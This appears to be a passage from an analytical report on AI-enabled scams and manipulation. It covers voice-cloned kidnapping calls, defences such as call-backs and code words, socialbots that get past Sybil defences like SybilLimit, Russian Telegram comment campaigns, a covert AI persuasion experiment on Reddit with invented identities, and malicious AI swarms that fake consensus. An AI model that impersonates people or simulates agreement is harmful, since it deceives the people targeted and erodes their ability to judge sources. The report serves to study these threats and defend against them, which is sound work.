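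This selection protects many people in epistemic retreat, at least for now. Someone who ignores unknown numbers, or who replies once and coldly, isn't worth a worker's time. But operators are selective because human conversation is expensive. In an invented example, a successful scam brings in $20,000. If a month of messages to one person costs $200 in labour, the operator breaks even at a 1% chance of success. If an AI does the same work for $10, a 0.05% chance is enough. Cheap conversation would make it profitable to keep writing to sceptical people for months, so the doubts that now make scammers give up might no longer protect them. This is a prediction based on costs, and nobody has yet documented it.

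The link between loneliness and using AI companions is well supported, but its cause is unclear. There is less evidence about the effect of having few personal contacts. In the Gallup study, young people who had friends they knew only online were more likely to use AI for companionship, but many of them may also have had friends they met in person. People with few contacts plausibly rely more on a companion and have fewer chances to hear it contradicted. To test this, researchers would need to count people's confidants before those people start using a companion, then follow the users for a year or more.

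There seems to be no direct evidence that distrust of institutions leads people to use AI companions or makes them more vulnerable to romance scams. Democrats and Republicans trusted chatbots about equally in the October 2025 survey, which doesn't suggest a strong link. But the survey asked about political information, which people may treat differently from personal advice.

The influence could also run in the opposite direction. In the flood-barrier experiment, most people who first agreed with the experts' recommendation abandoned it after a short talk with an AI. A companion that regularly questioned doctors, officials or reporters might make its user trust them less and rely more on the companion. This is conjecture, since the experts and the city were fictional and the experiment measured only the immediate effect. Surveys could begin to test it by asking the same people every year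 how much they trust institutions and how often they confide in an AI, to see which changes first.

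## A relative's voice on the phone, cloned by AI

An impersonated contact is a message, call or account made to seem as if it comes from someone the victim knows. The clearest example is an emergency call in a relative's voice. A romance scammer has to spend weeks winning a stranger's trust, but someone who can imitate the victim's daughter can skip this because the victim already trusts her daughter. People in epistemic retreat may be good at ignoring strangers and still trust a caller who sounds like a relative.

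Voice-cloning programs can use a recording of someone speaking to read out any text in that person's voice. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that three seconds of speech can be enough, and many people have posted far more than that on Instagram or TikTok. When the testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed six cloning products in 2025, four let its researchers copy a voice from public audio. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to do so.

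### Five hours in Martinez, California

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Then she heard a panicked voice that sounded like her daughter's, apologising and saying she loved her, until it cut off. The man ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave the house immediately.

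Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then said her daughter would be released at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she phoned her daughter and learned that she had been at work the whole time. The local police are investigating, but Del Mastro doesn't expect to get the money back.

The evidence that the voice was cloned is that her mother recognised it. Arshad mentions no recording or technical analysis of the call. Before voice cloning existed, extortionists faked kidnappings by having an accomplice scream into the phone, and a terrified parent might mistake any sobbing woman for her own child. A clone is quite likely, given how cheap the tools are and how sure Del Mastro was, but it isn't proven. Many other reports of cloned voices probably have the same weakness, because few people record a call like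 this.

The order not to speak and the question about whether anyone else was there fit other scammers' demands for secrecy. Nobody else had a chance to object, so the only correction came from the daughter. A call to her at the start would have ended the scam before any money was lost.

### Can people hear the difference?

The best-known test comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For real clips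 of two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and knew that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, which is better than guessing but of little use to someone whose relative seems to be calling in distress. If half of such calls were fake and families judged them as accurately as these listeners did, 37% of the calls they thought were real would be fake.

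The clips averaged only about five seconds, and people were better at spotting clones in longer ones, so a long conversation might make a clone easier to detect. Del Mastro's caller avoided that risk by letting her hear the voice only briefly.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether AI-generated voices can sound more human than real ones, since some AI-generated faces look more human to people than photographs of real faces do. With the tools available in October 2024, clones could sound as real as human voices, but not more so. Listeners also found the AI voices more dominant than the human ones, and some of the clones more trustworthy.

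Only 50 people took part in each of the two experiments, and the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings. This may have made the human voices sound less human, and the clones more convincing by comparison. But participants rated the voices' trustworthiness before learning that any were artificial, as they would in a real scam.

Spotting an AI voice may not protect people much anyway. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam and asked whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might, according to their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. The figure was 36.1% for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. The odds of complying with that call were about five times as high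 as for a call about a MasterCard account, which by a rough calculation persuaded one person in ten.

The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they thought it was an AI. The story also seems to matter a lot, since a human voice asking for a donation got 32.6% compliance. The distressed sister differed from the other callers in both story and voice, so the experiment can't show how much the cloning added. She also wasn't the participants' own sister, and nobody was on the line demanding money, so real compliance could be much higher or lower.

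Participants recognised 70% of the AI callers but correctly identified human callers only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. They were suspicious of most callers, and might also have doubted a daughter who really needed help.

### A voice the listener has known for years

All these experiments used strangers' voices, and Barrington's listeners had to compare two short clips. Del Mastro had heard her daughter speak for 37 years, and that familiarity could make a parent much harder to fool.

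Research on familiar voices gives this hope some support. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people recognised personally familiar voices very accurately and noticed small deviations in rhythm, timing and accent. In the paper's own first study, 17 students heard an animated character speak in the cloned voice of a lecturer they knew. In the second, 65 fans of an online creator heard an animated character speak in the creator's cloned voice, and they often recognised it but remarked that it wasn't quite right.

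However, those fans were calmly judging a stiff cartoon figure that read out trivia, and the researchers used freely available cloning programs that are now a few years old. Kuch and colleagues also note that people can recognise whose voice has been cloned but are only slightly better than chance at telling that the clone is synthetic. They say their results may not apply to relatives or close friends.

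Familiarity may also make it harder to listen critically. *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a review by Pinheiro (2025), reports that voices people value seem more emotionally intense to them, and that familiar voices engage brain regions involved in emotion and reward. A mother may be better than anyone at noticing a wrong vowel in her daughter's speech, but she may struggle to think about vowels while she hears what sounds like her daughter screaming.

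Fear may be especially hard to judge. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, asked 17 Mandarin speakers to identify emotions in cloned voices. The listeners took longer to recognise fear in the cloned voice of someone they knew than in a stranger's, though they weren't clearly less accurate. A broadcasting student had performed the emotions, so listeners heard a familiar voice expressing fear the way another woman would. A scammer has a similar problem, because few people post recordings of themselves sobbing. But most parents have never heard their adult children in fear for their lives, so they have nothing to compare the call with.

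Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of voice cloning between people who know each other, reported in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from what appeared to be the volunteer's number. The researchers found the combination "highly persuasive". The study is too small to estimate how often people would believe such a call, and because it combined the cloned voice with the faked number, it can't separate their effects. There seems to be no larger experiment with relatives' voices. Families would be unwise to rely on recognizing a voice until it is known how often a parent would catch a good clone.

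### Less than 1% of reported AI losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million. It was the first edition to count AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so it can't show whether they are rising.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of total |
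|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 70.7% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19 million | 2.1% |
| Family-distress calls (included in the row above) | just over $5 million | about 0.6% |
| Everything else | $242 million | 27.1% |

The scam that gets the most attention thus accounts for about one dollar in every 180 (5 ÷ 893 = 0.0056). That share may be too high, because the $5 million may include family-distress calls that didn't involve AI.

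Many victims never report a scam. The FBI counted losses of $20.9 billion from all internet crime in 2025, while a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that scams cost American adults about $68 billion. But investment fraud is underreported too. True losses from distress calls would have to be about 126 times the reported figure to match the AI-related investment losses in the table.

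The bigger difficulty is knowing whether AI was involved. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. It points out that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI the scammers used, which makes the count too low. But a complaint about a worthless "AI trading robot" might be counted even if the scammers used no AI. Distress calls may be unusually likely to get the label, since people fooled by a familiar voice will now suspect a clone. If so, these calls make up an even smaller share of the true losses from AI than of the reported ones.

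The total may be low partly because these scams reach few people. To call a particular mother, a scammer has to find a recording of her daughter, learn that they are related and get the mother's number, while an investment advert needs none of this. AI could do much of that research cheaply. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automated scam calls using the better voice models can already make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, while the same calls made by people on American wages would lose $27 an hour. But their estimate covers several kinds of scam and doesn't show that calls tailored to individual families would be profitable.

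These calls also cause harm that dollar losses don't measure. Del Mastro spent five hours believing that her daughter might die, and a refund would not undo that. A family that has been through this may hesitate over a real call for help. Cloning is a particular problem for people who rely on voices to recognize others. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, one participant said that AI imitations were so good that "you can't really tell the difference".

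A cloned relative could also pass on a political lie or false medical advice. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call from a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Its maker was paid $150, according to Barrington and colleagues. There seems to be no documented case of anyone doing this with a relative's voice, and it would probably work less well than a scam for money. A payment is hard to reverse, but someone whose "brother" has told her to refuse a vaccine may well mention it when she next speaks to her real brother, so the impersonator would have to get her to act before then.

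### "Hi Mum" messages

Scammers can pretend to be somebody's child without imitating the child's voice. In the "Hi Mum" scam, a parent gets a text from an unknown number, such as "Hi Mum, I've broken my phone, this is my new number". After a few messages, the scammer claims to have an urgent bill and to be locked out of their bank account. The scam was common in Britain and Australia by 2022, and a person needs only a phone to run it.

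The scammer doesn't have to know whose parent they are writing to. They can send the same text to thousands of numbers and target the people who reply with a child's name. In the formula's terms, the text has a much wider reach than a cloned call but probably a lower acceptance rate, since it contains no evidence of identity. The broken phone explains the unknown number, why the child is texting instead of calling, and why the parent shouldn't try the old number.

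AI could improve this scam by handling thousands of replies at once, or by copying a child's spelling and jokes from stolen messages. But the scam already works without AI, which suggests that it succeeds mostly because of the parent's relationship with the child. Many parents will help before checking who is asking, whether the request comes in a perfect voice or a badly spelled text. To find out how much the voice adds, researchers could randomly assign consenting families to receive the same request as a text, a call from a stranger about their relative, or a call in the relative's cloned voice.

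### Calling back on a known number

The simplest defence is to hang up and call the relative on a number already known to be theirs. A caller can fake the number that appears on an incoming call, and *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) explains that once the first network accepts a false number, the networks after it trust that number without checking. But when somebody dials a number, the network connects them to the phone that really has it.

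Many people treat the number on the screen as proof anyway. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) ran ten phone scams on 3,000 people at a university without warning them first. Faking the caller ID significantly helped trick people into revealing their Social Security numbers. A call that shows "Anna" and sounds like Anna should therefore get the same check as a call from an unknown number.

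To defeat the check, a scammer would have to take over Anna's real number, usually by persuading her phone company to move it to another SIM card. The FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025, out of more than a million in total. Messaging accounts are easier to break into, so writing back to Anna in the chat where the request arrived doesn't confirm that she sent it.

The more common problem is getting people to make the call. A parent who believes a kidnapper is listening may think that hanging up would get her child killed. The relative may also not answer because she is driving or in a meeting, and the unanswered call then seems to confirm the story. Somebody else in the room could phone the relative or her workplace while the parent keeps the caller talking. Del Mastro's caller asked whether she was alone, presumably for this reason.

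### Code words

A family can also agree on a secret word and ask for it whenever a relative calls in trouble. Even a perfect clone of the relative's voice wouldn't help a scammer guess the word. Unlike a call-back, this check works when the relative really has lost her phone and is calling from a stranger's. The seven pairs in the experiment by Sharevski and colleagues saw a secret word as the only immediate defence.

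The word has to stay secret. A pet's name is a bad choice if the pet has appeared on Instagram. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) advises families to agree on the word out loud. If they do it in a group chat, anyone who breaks into one member's account can read it.

A code word alone might not have saved Del Mastro. She heard a burst of panic and then a man giving orders, with no chance to question her daughter. She could have demanded that the man get the word from her daughter, but he would have had an excuse ready. A code word protects people only if they have also decided not to send money without it until they have reached the relative some other way. Even then, a frightened person may forget to ask for it. A daughter who has really been in a car crash may also forget the word, so a wrong answer should lead to more checks rather than end the call.

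There seems to be no reliable figure for how many families have a code word, and no published test of whether people remember to use one under stress. The campaign site Stay Safe Online offers a simulation, made with the non-profit CivAI, in which an AI may cry or yell at the visitor. The simulation is sensible practice, but it isn't a trial of whether people remember the word. The benefit of code words could easily be small. If one family in five had a code word and half of those remembered to ask for it, code words would stop at most one scam in ten.

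A proper test of code words would resemble the fake phishing emails that companies send to their staff. Families would agree to take part, and some of them, chosen at random, would set up a code word. Months later, each family would get an unexpected staged call in a relative's cloned voice. Researchers would also have to stage some calls from the real relative, to see how often relying on a code word makes people refuse someone who needs help. Staging an emergency as frightening as a kidnapping would be unethical, so the results would probably overstate how well code words work.

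### Why close families may find this easier

Both checks depend on the relationship the scammer is exploiting. People who talk every day know each other's numbers and routines. A mother who knows her daughter started a shift at nine has a reason to doubt the kidnapping, and she can phone a son-in-law or a colleague if her daughter doesn't pick up. Even without a code word, she can ask the caller what they argued about last Christmas. A stranger using a cloned voice can't answer that without having read the family's messages.

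One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* said that scammers had called older people she knew, using AI voices to fake family emergencies, and that her family later agreed on code words without any official help. A family that distrusts the police and never watches the news could do the same, as long as one member has heard of the scam.

That last condition may be a weak point of epistemic retreat, because DeLiema and colleagues found that people most often learn about scams from news stories. A close family in which nobody follows the news may never think of choosing a code word, even if they would be very good at using one.

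Checking a caller's identity can also be awkward between close relatives. Where correcting an elder is rude, a grandson may not dare to ask his grandfather to prove who he is. Agreeing on the check in advance should help, because the grandfather will already have consented to the question. People who trust only one or two relatives may have nobody left whose advice they would take if the scammer is imitating one and the other doesn't answer the phone.

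## False members in friend networks and small groups

A false member is an automated or invented person whom a network or group has accepted as a real participant. A mother who doubts a call in her daughter's voice can phone her daughter, but people who doubt a false member have no real person to call. The most they can do is ask whether anyone has met the newcomer.

False members could undo much of the protection that relying on personal contacts seems to offer. Someone who ignores strangers may still listen to a friend of a friend or care what other people in a local group think.

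### A hundred automated accounts on Facebook

The best-known test dates from 2011, when automated accounts couldn't yet hold much of a conversation. For *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 such accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts sent 8,570 friend requests, and 3,055 people accepted.

The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of the users who had accepted, and 54.6% accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, up to about 80%. The accounts also received 331 friend requests from friends of their new friends.

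A mutual friend makes an account seem trustworthy. Someone who sees that her cousin is friends with an account may assume the cousin has met its owner, when the cousin only accepted a stranger's request to be polite. Each person who accepts without checking becomes another mutual friend, which gives the next person more reason to trust the account.

Mutual friends probably don't explain the whole rise, though. In the random sample, people with many friends were more likely to accept a request. People found through someone's friend list also tend to have more friends than average, because popular people appear on more lists. The second group might therefore have accepted more often even without a mutual friend. Boshmaf and colleagues didn't assign mutual friends at random, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the rise came from each.

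A later test, reported in *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (2016), targeted specific people. For each of three organisations, an automated Facebook account tried to befriend the friends of ten chosen people before approaching the ten themselves. Of the 30 people targeted, 16 accepted (five, seven and four in the three organisations). Someone who refuses strangers may still accept a request that several colleagues seem to vouch for.

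Accepting a friend request doesn't mean believing what the new friend says. The 2011 accounts did little except post random quotations and didn't try to persuade anyone. Users and platforms may also have become more careful since then. But a chatbot today can answer messages for weeks, which might make a false friend much more convincing than those accounts.

Even the 2011 accounts gained access to contact details that a scammer would need to imitate a relative on the phone. Among the people who accepted their friend requests, the share whose email address the accounts could see rose from 2.4% to 71.8%, and the share whose phone number they could see rose from 0.9% to 21.1%. Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, apparently because users had reported them as spam.

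### How friendships can limit the number of false members

Computer scientists had already been looking for a way to keep false members out of online networks. An attacker can create a million accounts and link them to each other, but can link one to a real person only by winning that person over. A link between a real member and a false one is called an attack edge. In *SybilGuard* (2006), Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues used the difficulty of creating attack edges to design a test for false members that members' computers could run without a central authority checking identities.

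In SybilGuard, each member's computer traces a long walk through the network, from friend to friend. A member accepts a newcomer only if their walks cross. Each person along the way follows a fixed rule, such as sending every walk that arrives from Anna on to Ben. Two walks that use the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on.

The length of the walks follows from the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Suppose a network has *n* real members and two walks each visit *c*√*n* of them at random. The chance that the walks have nobody in common is about e^(−*c*²), so they cross 63% of the time with *c* = 1 and 98% with *c* = 2. In a well-connected network, a walk takes about log *n* steps to reach a person who is effectively random, so visiting about √*n* random people takes roughly √*n* × log *n* steps.

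A false member's walk can meet a real member's only by crossing an attack edge. All walks that cross the same attack edge then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. The number of different walks through that edge therefore can't exceed the number of steps in a walk, which is about √*n* × log *n*. The people along the path register only one identity for each walk, so an attacker can get at most about that many accounts accepted through each attack edge, however many they create.

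Two years later, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, replaced the long walk with many short ones and reduced the limit to about log *n* false members per attack edge. For a million real members, ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, the two limits are:

SybilGuard: √1,000,000 × log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 1,000 × 20 = 20,000

SybilLimit: log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20

The constants matter in practice, and in simulations of a network this size both methods did better than the formulas suggest.

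| For a million real members | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False members per attack edge, rough formula | 20,000 | 20 |
| False members per attack edge, simulation | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges needed for false members to outnumber real ones, simulation | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

### When friendship becomes cheap

Both methods depend on attack edges being scarce. Yu and colleagues assumed that links represent real trust between people, but Facebook friendships turned out to be much easier to get. In the 2011 experiment, 102 false accounts obtained 3,055 of them, about 30 each. A limit of ten false members per attack edge doesn't stop an attacker who has about 30 attack edges per false member. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that this way of detecting false identities is ineffective on networks like Facebook. Researchers later found a similar pattern on the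 Chinese network Renren, where many false accounts had no links to each other but plenty to real users.

A stricter definition of personal contacts could count only people who talk to each other regularly. That would have excluded the fake accounts of 2011, but it might not exclude a language model. In the texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants spent a week writing to an AI they thought was a person and came to trust it more than the human partner.

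The romance scam example used invented prices of $200 for a month of human messages and $10 for the same work by an AI. At those prices, if one month-long attempt in five succeeds, 100,000 friendships would cost an attacker $100 million with human workers and $5 million with an AI. SybilLimit's mathematics would still be correct, but many more attackers could afford to get past it.

The second assumption is that real members form one well-connected network, so that a short walk can end up almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from two social sites and a database of researchers, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Epistemic retreat could make the assumption less accurate. A community that keeps to itself has many internal links and few external ones, as does a cluster of false accounts. The more people withdraw into closed circles, the harder it is for a method like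 this to tell a real circle from an invented one.

The formulas are also of little use to small groups. For a chat with 12 real members, √12 × log₂ 12 is about 12, so one attack edge could let in about as many false members as real ones. Small groups have to rely on their members having met. A family chat that admits only relatives has no attack edges unless somebody invites a stranger or loses control of their account. A neighbourhood group that anyone can join through a link has almost no protection, though its members may consider it just as local and trustworthy.

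### Invented neighbours in occupied Ukraine

One of the largest documented attempts to fake local opinion took place on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels where readers can comment. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), a joint study with the company OpenMinds, identified 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments between January 2024 and April 2025. These accounts left 316,790 comments in channels for Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine.

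About 9,600 comments dealt with repairs to the water supply, and thousands of others praised schools, clinics or roads under Russian administration. The accounts posted this kind of praise almost twice as often in the occupied areas' channels as in the other channels where they were active. DFRLab thinks the aim was to create the appearance of local agreement, not necessarily to persuade anyone.

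In the first 110 channels the researchers examined, automated accounts wrote 96,684 of 2.9 million comments, or about one in thirty. Their share varied a lot, so they could look like a majority in some discussions. Under one post about drone attacks, they had written five of the six comments.

The evidence that AI wrote the comments is indirect. Many had correct grammar but made little sense, and some accidentally criticised Russia. The same message also appeared in hundreds of slightly different versions, as one would expect if a language model had rewritten it. But only about a third of the comments were unique, so much of the campaign was copying. The evidence is better for an earlier campaign of political comments on Telegram, because OpenAI, whose models wrote them, reported it in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

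Most of the accounts DFRLab found were not very convincing as false members. They rarely had profile photos, some changed from a woman's name to a man's, and most posted isolated comments without talking to anybody. However, the researchers searched for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated themselves, so they would have missed any that behaved like ordinary neighbours. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, invented Ukrainians did reply and even debate on pages run by the occupation authorities, according to The Moscow Times' *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* (2025).

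These counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers can hardly survey people freely under occupation, and residents who praise the authorities may do so out of fear. Conditions favour the campaign more than they would elsewhere, because Russia has blocked Ukrainian television and cut residents off from many other sources. But a cheerful comment about repairs won't persuade residents who still have no running water.

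### Groups in which everyone else is false

Sometimes the attacker builds the whole group and waits for real people to join. DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova’s local political discourse* (2025) describes 39 channels made to look as if they belonged to different Moldovan localities. Chatbots posted greetings, local news and political commentary in each, with the region's name filled in. The channels' profile pictures were AI-generated. DFRLab thinks the network probably originated in Russia.

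Investment-club scams use the same reversal, with scammers inviting the victim into their own circle instead of entering the victim's. An advert or a message invites someone into a group chat where a supposed expert gives tips, and other investors thank the expert and post pictures of their profits. Some or all of these investors' accounts belong to the scammers. In SybilGuard's terms, the scammers need only one attack edge, which the victim creates by joining the group.

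Scammers could fill such groups with human workers before language models existed, so a lively chat doesn't prove that AI is involved. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT daily in one-to-one romance scams. I infer from this that a program could probably play several investors at once. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many of the fake investors in these groups are automated. The FBI counted $632 million in AI-related investment losses for 2025, but that total includes every kind of investment fraud.

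It is also unclear how much the false investors add. People who join may already be keen to invest, and the expert's promises alone might persuade them to pay. But in one experiment described in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants who watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed their liking for a topic more than those whom the robot tried to persuade directly. If investment decisions work the same way, a person who sees four strangers follow the expert's tip may be more likely to follow it than someone who receives it privately.

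### The secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they reward it with a symbol called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on the forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments.

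*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment and compared the results with those of ordinary comments by forum members.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI that had only the post | 17% |
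| AI trained on the forum's own successful comments | 9% |
| Forum members | 3% |

According to the researchers, no forum member suggested that an AI had written the comments. Using guesses about the poster made no clear difference to persuasion, which fits the trials in which personal details barely made an AI more persuasive. The AI trained to sound like the forum was the least persuasive, so imitating a group's style may help less than having good arguments. But that AI was also built on different models, which could explain part of the gap.

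The comparison with humans may overstate the AI's advantage, because some forum members dash off one careless sentence, whereas the researchers' system wrote 16 replies to each post and picked the most promising. A fairer comparison is with individual members who comment regularly, and the two best versions of the AI still did better than about 98% of them.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. If the three groups were the same size and none of the discarded posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. So the deletions alone can't easily explain the result.

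Lies about who was speaking may explain some of the success. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. An argument about a sensitive subject can sound more credible from somebody who claims personal experience of it. The researchers didn't compare comments with and without an invented identity, so nobody knows how much the identities helped.

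People on this forum have also asked strangers to change their minds, and they can award a delta when they concede only a small point. A member of a closed group may react very differently to an unwelcome opinion from a newcomer. The experiment shows that an AI can pass as a participant and argue well in an open forum, but not that it gained anyone's personal trust.

The members had not agreed to take part, and neither the moderators nor Reddit knew about the study. Critics also objected to the invented identities and the guesses about people's personal characteristics. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, adds that at least some of the AI agents were instructed to disregard ethical concerns. A manipulator wouldn't ask for consent either, and telling people about the AI in advance might have ruined the test. But some kind of consent was possible, since Velez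 and colleagues studied covert persuasion among volunteers who knew they might encounter persuasive information.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the researchers had not made changes that its ethics committee recommended. The lead researcher received a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. The figures therefore come only from a short summary written before the experiment ended.

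### Can several AIs sway one person?

An attacker can add several false members to a group instead of relying on one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues, such as self-driving cars, with one, three or five AI agents. The agents gave the same arguments in every condition, so only the number of agents changed. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

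People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who faced only one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some people seemed to hold more firmly to their own opinion when they faced five. When the agents shared the participant's opinion, five made it more extreme than three did.

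The larger groups seem to have influenced people through social pressure. Six of the 30 people who talked to five agents reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with one of those who talked to a single agent. One participant felt shut out of a clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But people didn't find the arguments more accurate when more agents made them. Song and colleagues suggest this is because people see several AIs as copies of one source.

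That explanation implies that hidden AIs could be more persuasive than the ones in this experiment. People who think three neighbours independently reached the same view have a reason to take it seriously, besides any wish to fit in. But the study was small, with about 30 people per group, and the difference between one and three agents was clear for only one of the two topics. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that other evidence on whether AI creates pressure to conform is mixed.

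The proportion of AI members may matter as well as their number. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents who had to find a common way of describing an abstract shape. Over 40 rounds, members exchanged descriptions with random partners. When one member in eight was an AI, the group agreed somewhat more closely than an all-human group, and the AIs tended to adapt to the humans. When a third were AIs, agreement fell by 23%, but the AIs contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions. When three quarters were AIs, the group agreed closely again, but on the AIs' way of describing the shape.

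People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but many adopted it once it became common. Four false members in a chat with eight real ones would make up a third of the group, so an attacker wouldn't need many accounts to influence how a small group talks. However, the wording described shapes, and people probably care little whether a shape is called a rabbit or a set of triangles. They are likely to defend their political views harder, and they may also ask who the four newcomers are.

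### AI swarms and simulated agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), published in *Science* in 2026, predicts that a malicious swarm combining these abilities could join many communities at once and make a fringe opinion look like everyone's. The paper defines such a swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

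Simulated agreement would mislead even people who reason well. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each neighbour, judging independently, is right 60% of the time. If five neighbours agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If one person controls all five accounts, their agreement is only as good as that person's opinion, so the probability is 60% at best, and if that person is lying, the agreement is no evidence at all. A reader who mistakes the accounts for five independent neighbours will be far too confident, even if nothing in the messages is false.

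Most of the paper's account is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. They also cite past evidence, including deepfakes in the 2024 elections and laboratory experiments in which language models changed firmly held beliefs. Their main historical example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, shows why activity shouldn't be equated with effect. One percent of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Human workers ran that operation, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to overcome some of its limits, but an AI swarm that mostly talks to people who already agree would have the same problem.

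*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), reports that by October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The researchers expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge, contacts and judgement while AI supplies translation and volume. These would be more dangerous for small groups than a swarm working alone, because a real, trusted member could introduce several false ones. Each introduction would create an attack edge that suspicion of strangers could not prevent.

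The *Science* paper predicts that people who can no longer tell who is real will react in part by retreating into private groups. It describes the effects as mixed, since private groups can have better norms and more context but may also expose their members to fewer opposing views. Corrections are already rare in such groups, and if each group receives a different false claim, a public rebuttal may never reach the people who need it, as Ferrara argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026).

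Even a group with no false members can spread what false accounts say. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe how this could happen in African countries where many people are offline. A teacher or religious leader sees an apparent consensus online and repeats it in conversation, or a radio presenter mentions it on air. The listeners never see the false accounts, and the claim may reach them without the odd wording or empty profile that could have given it away.
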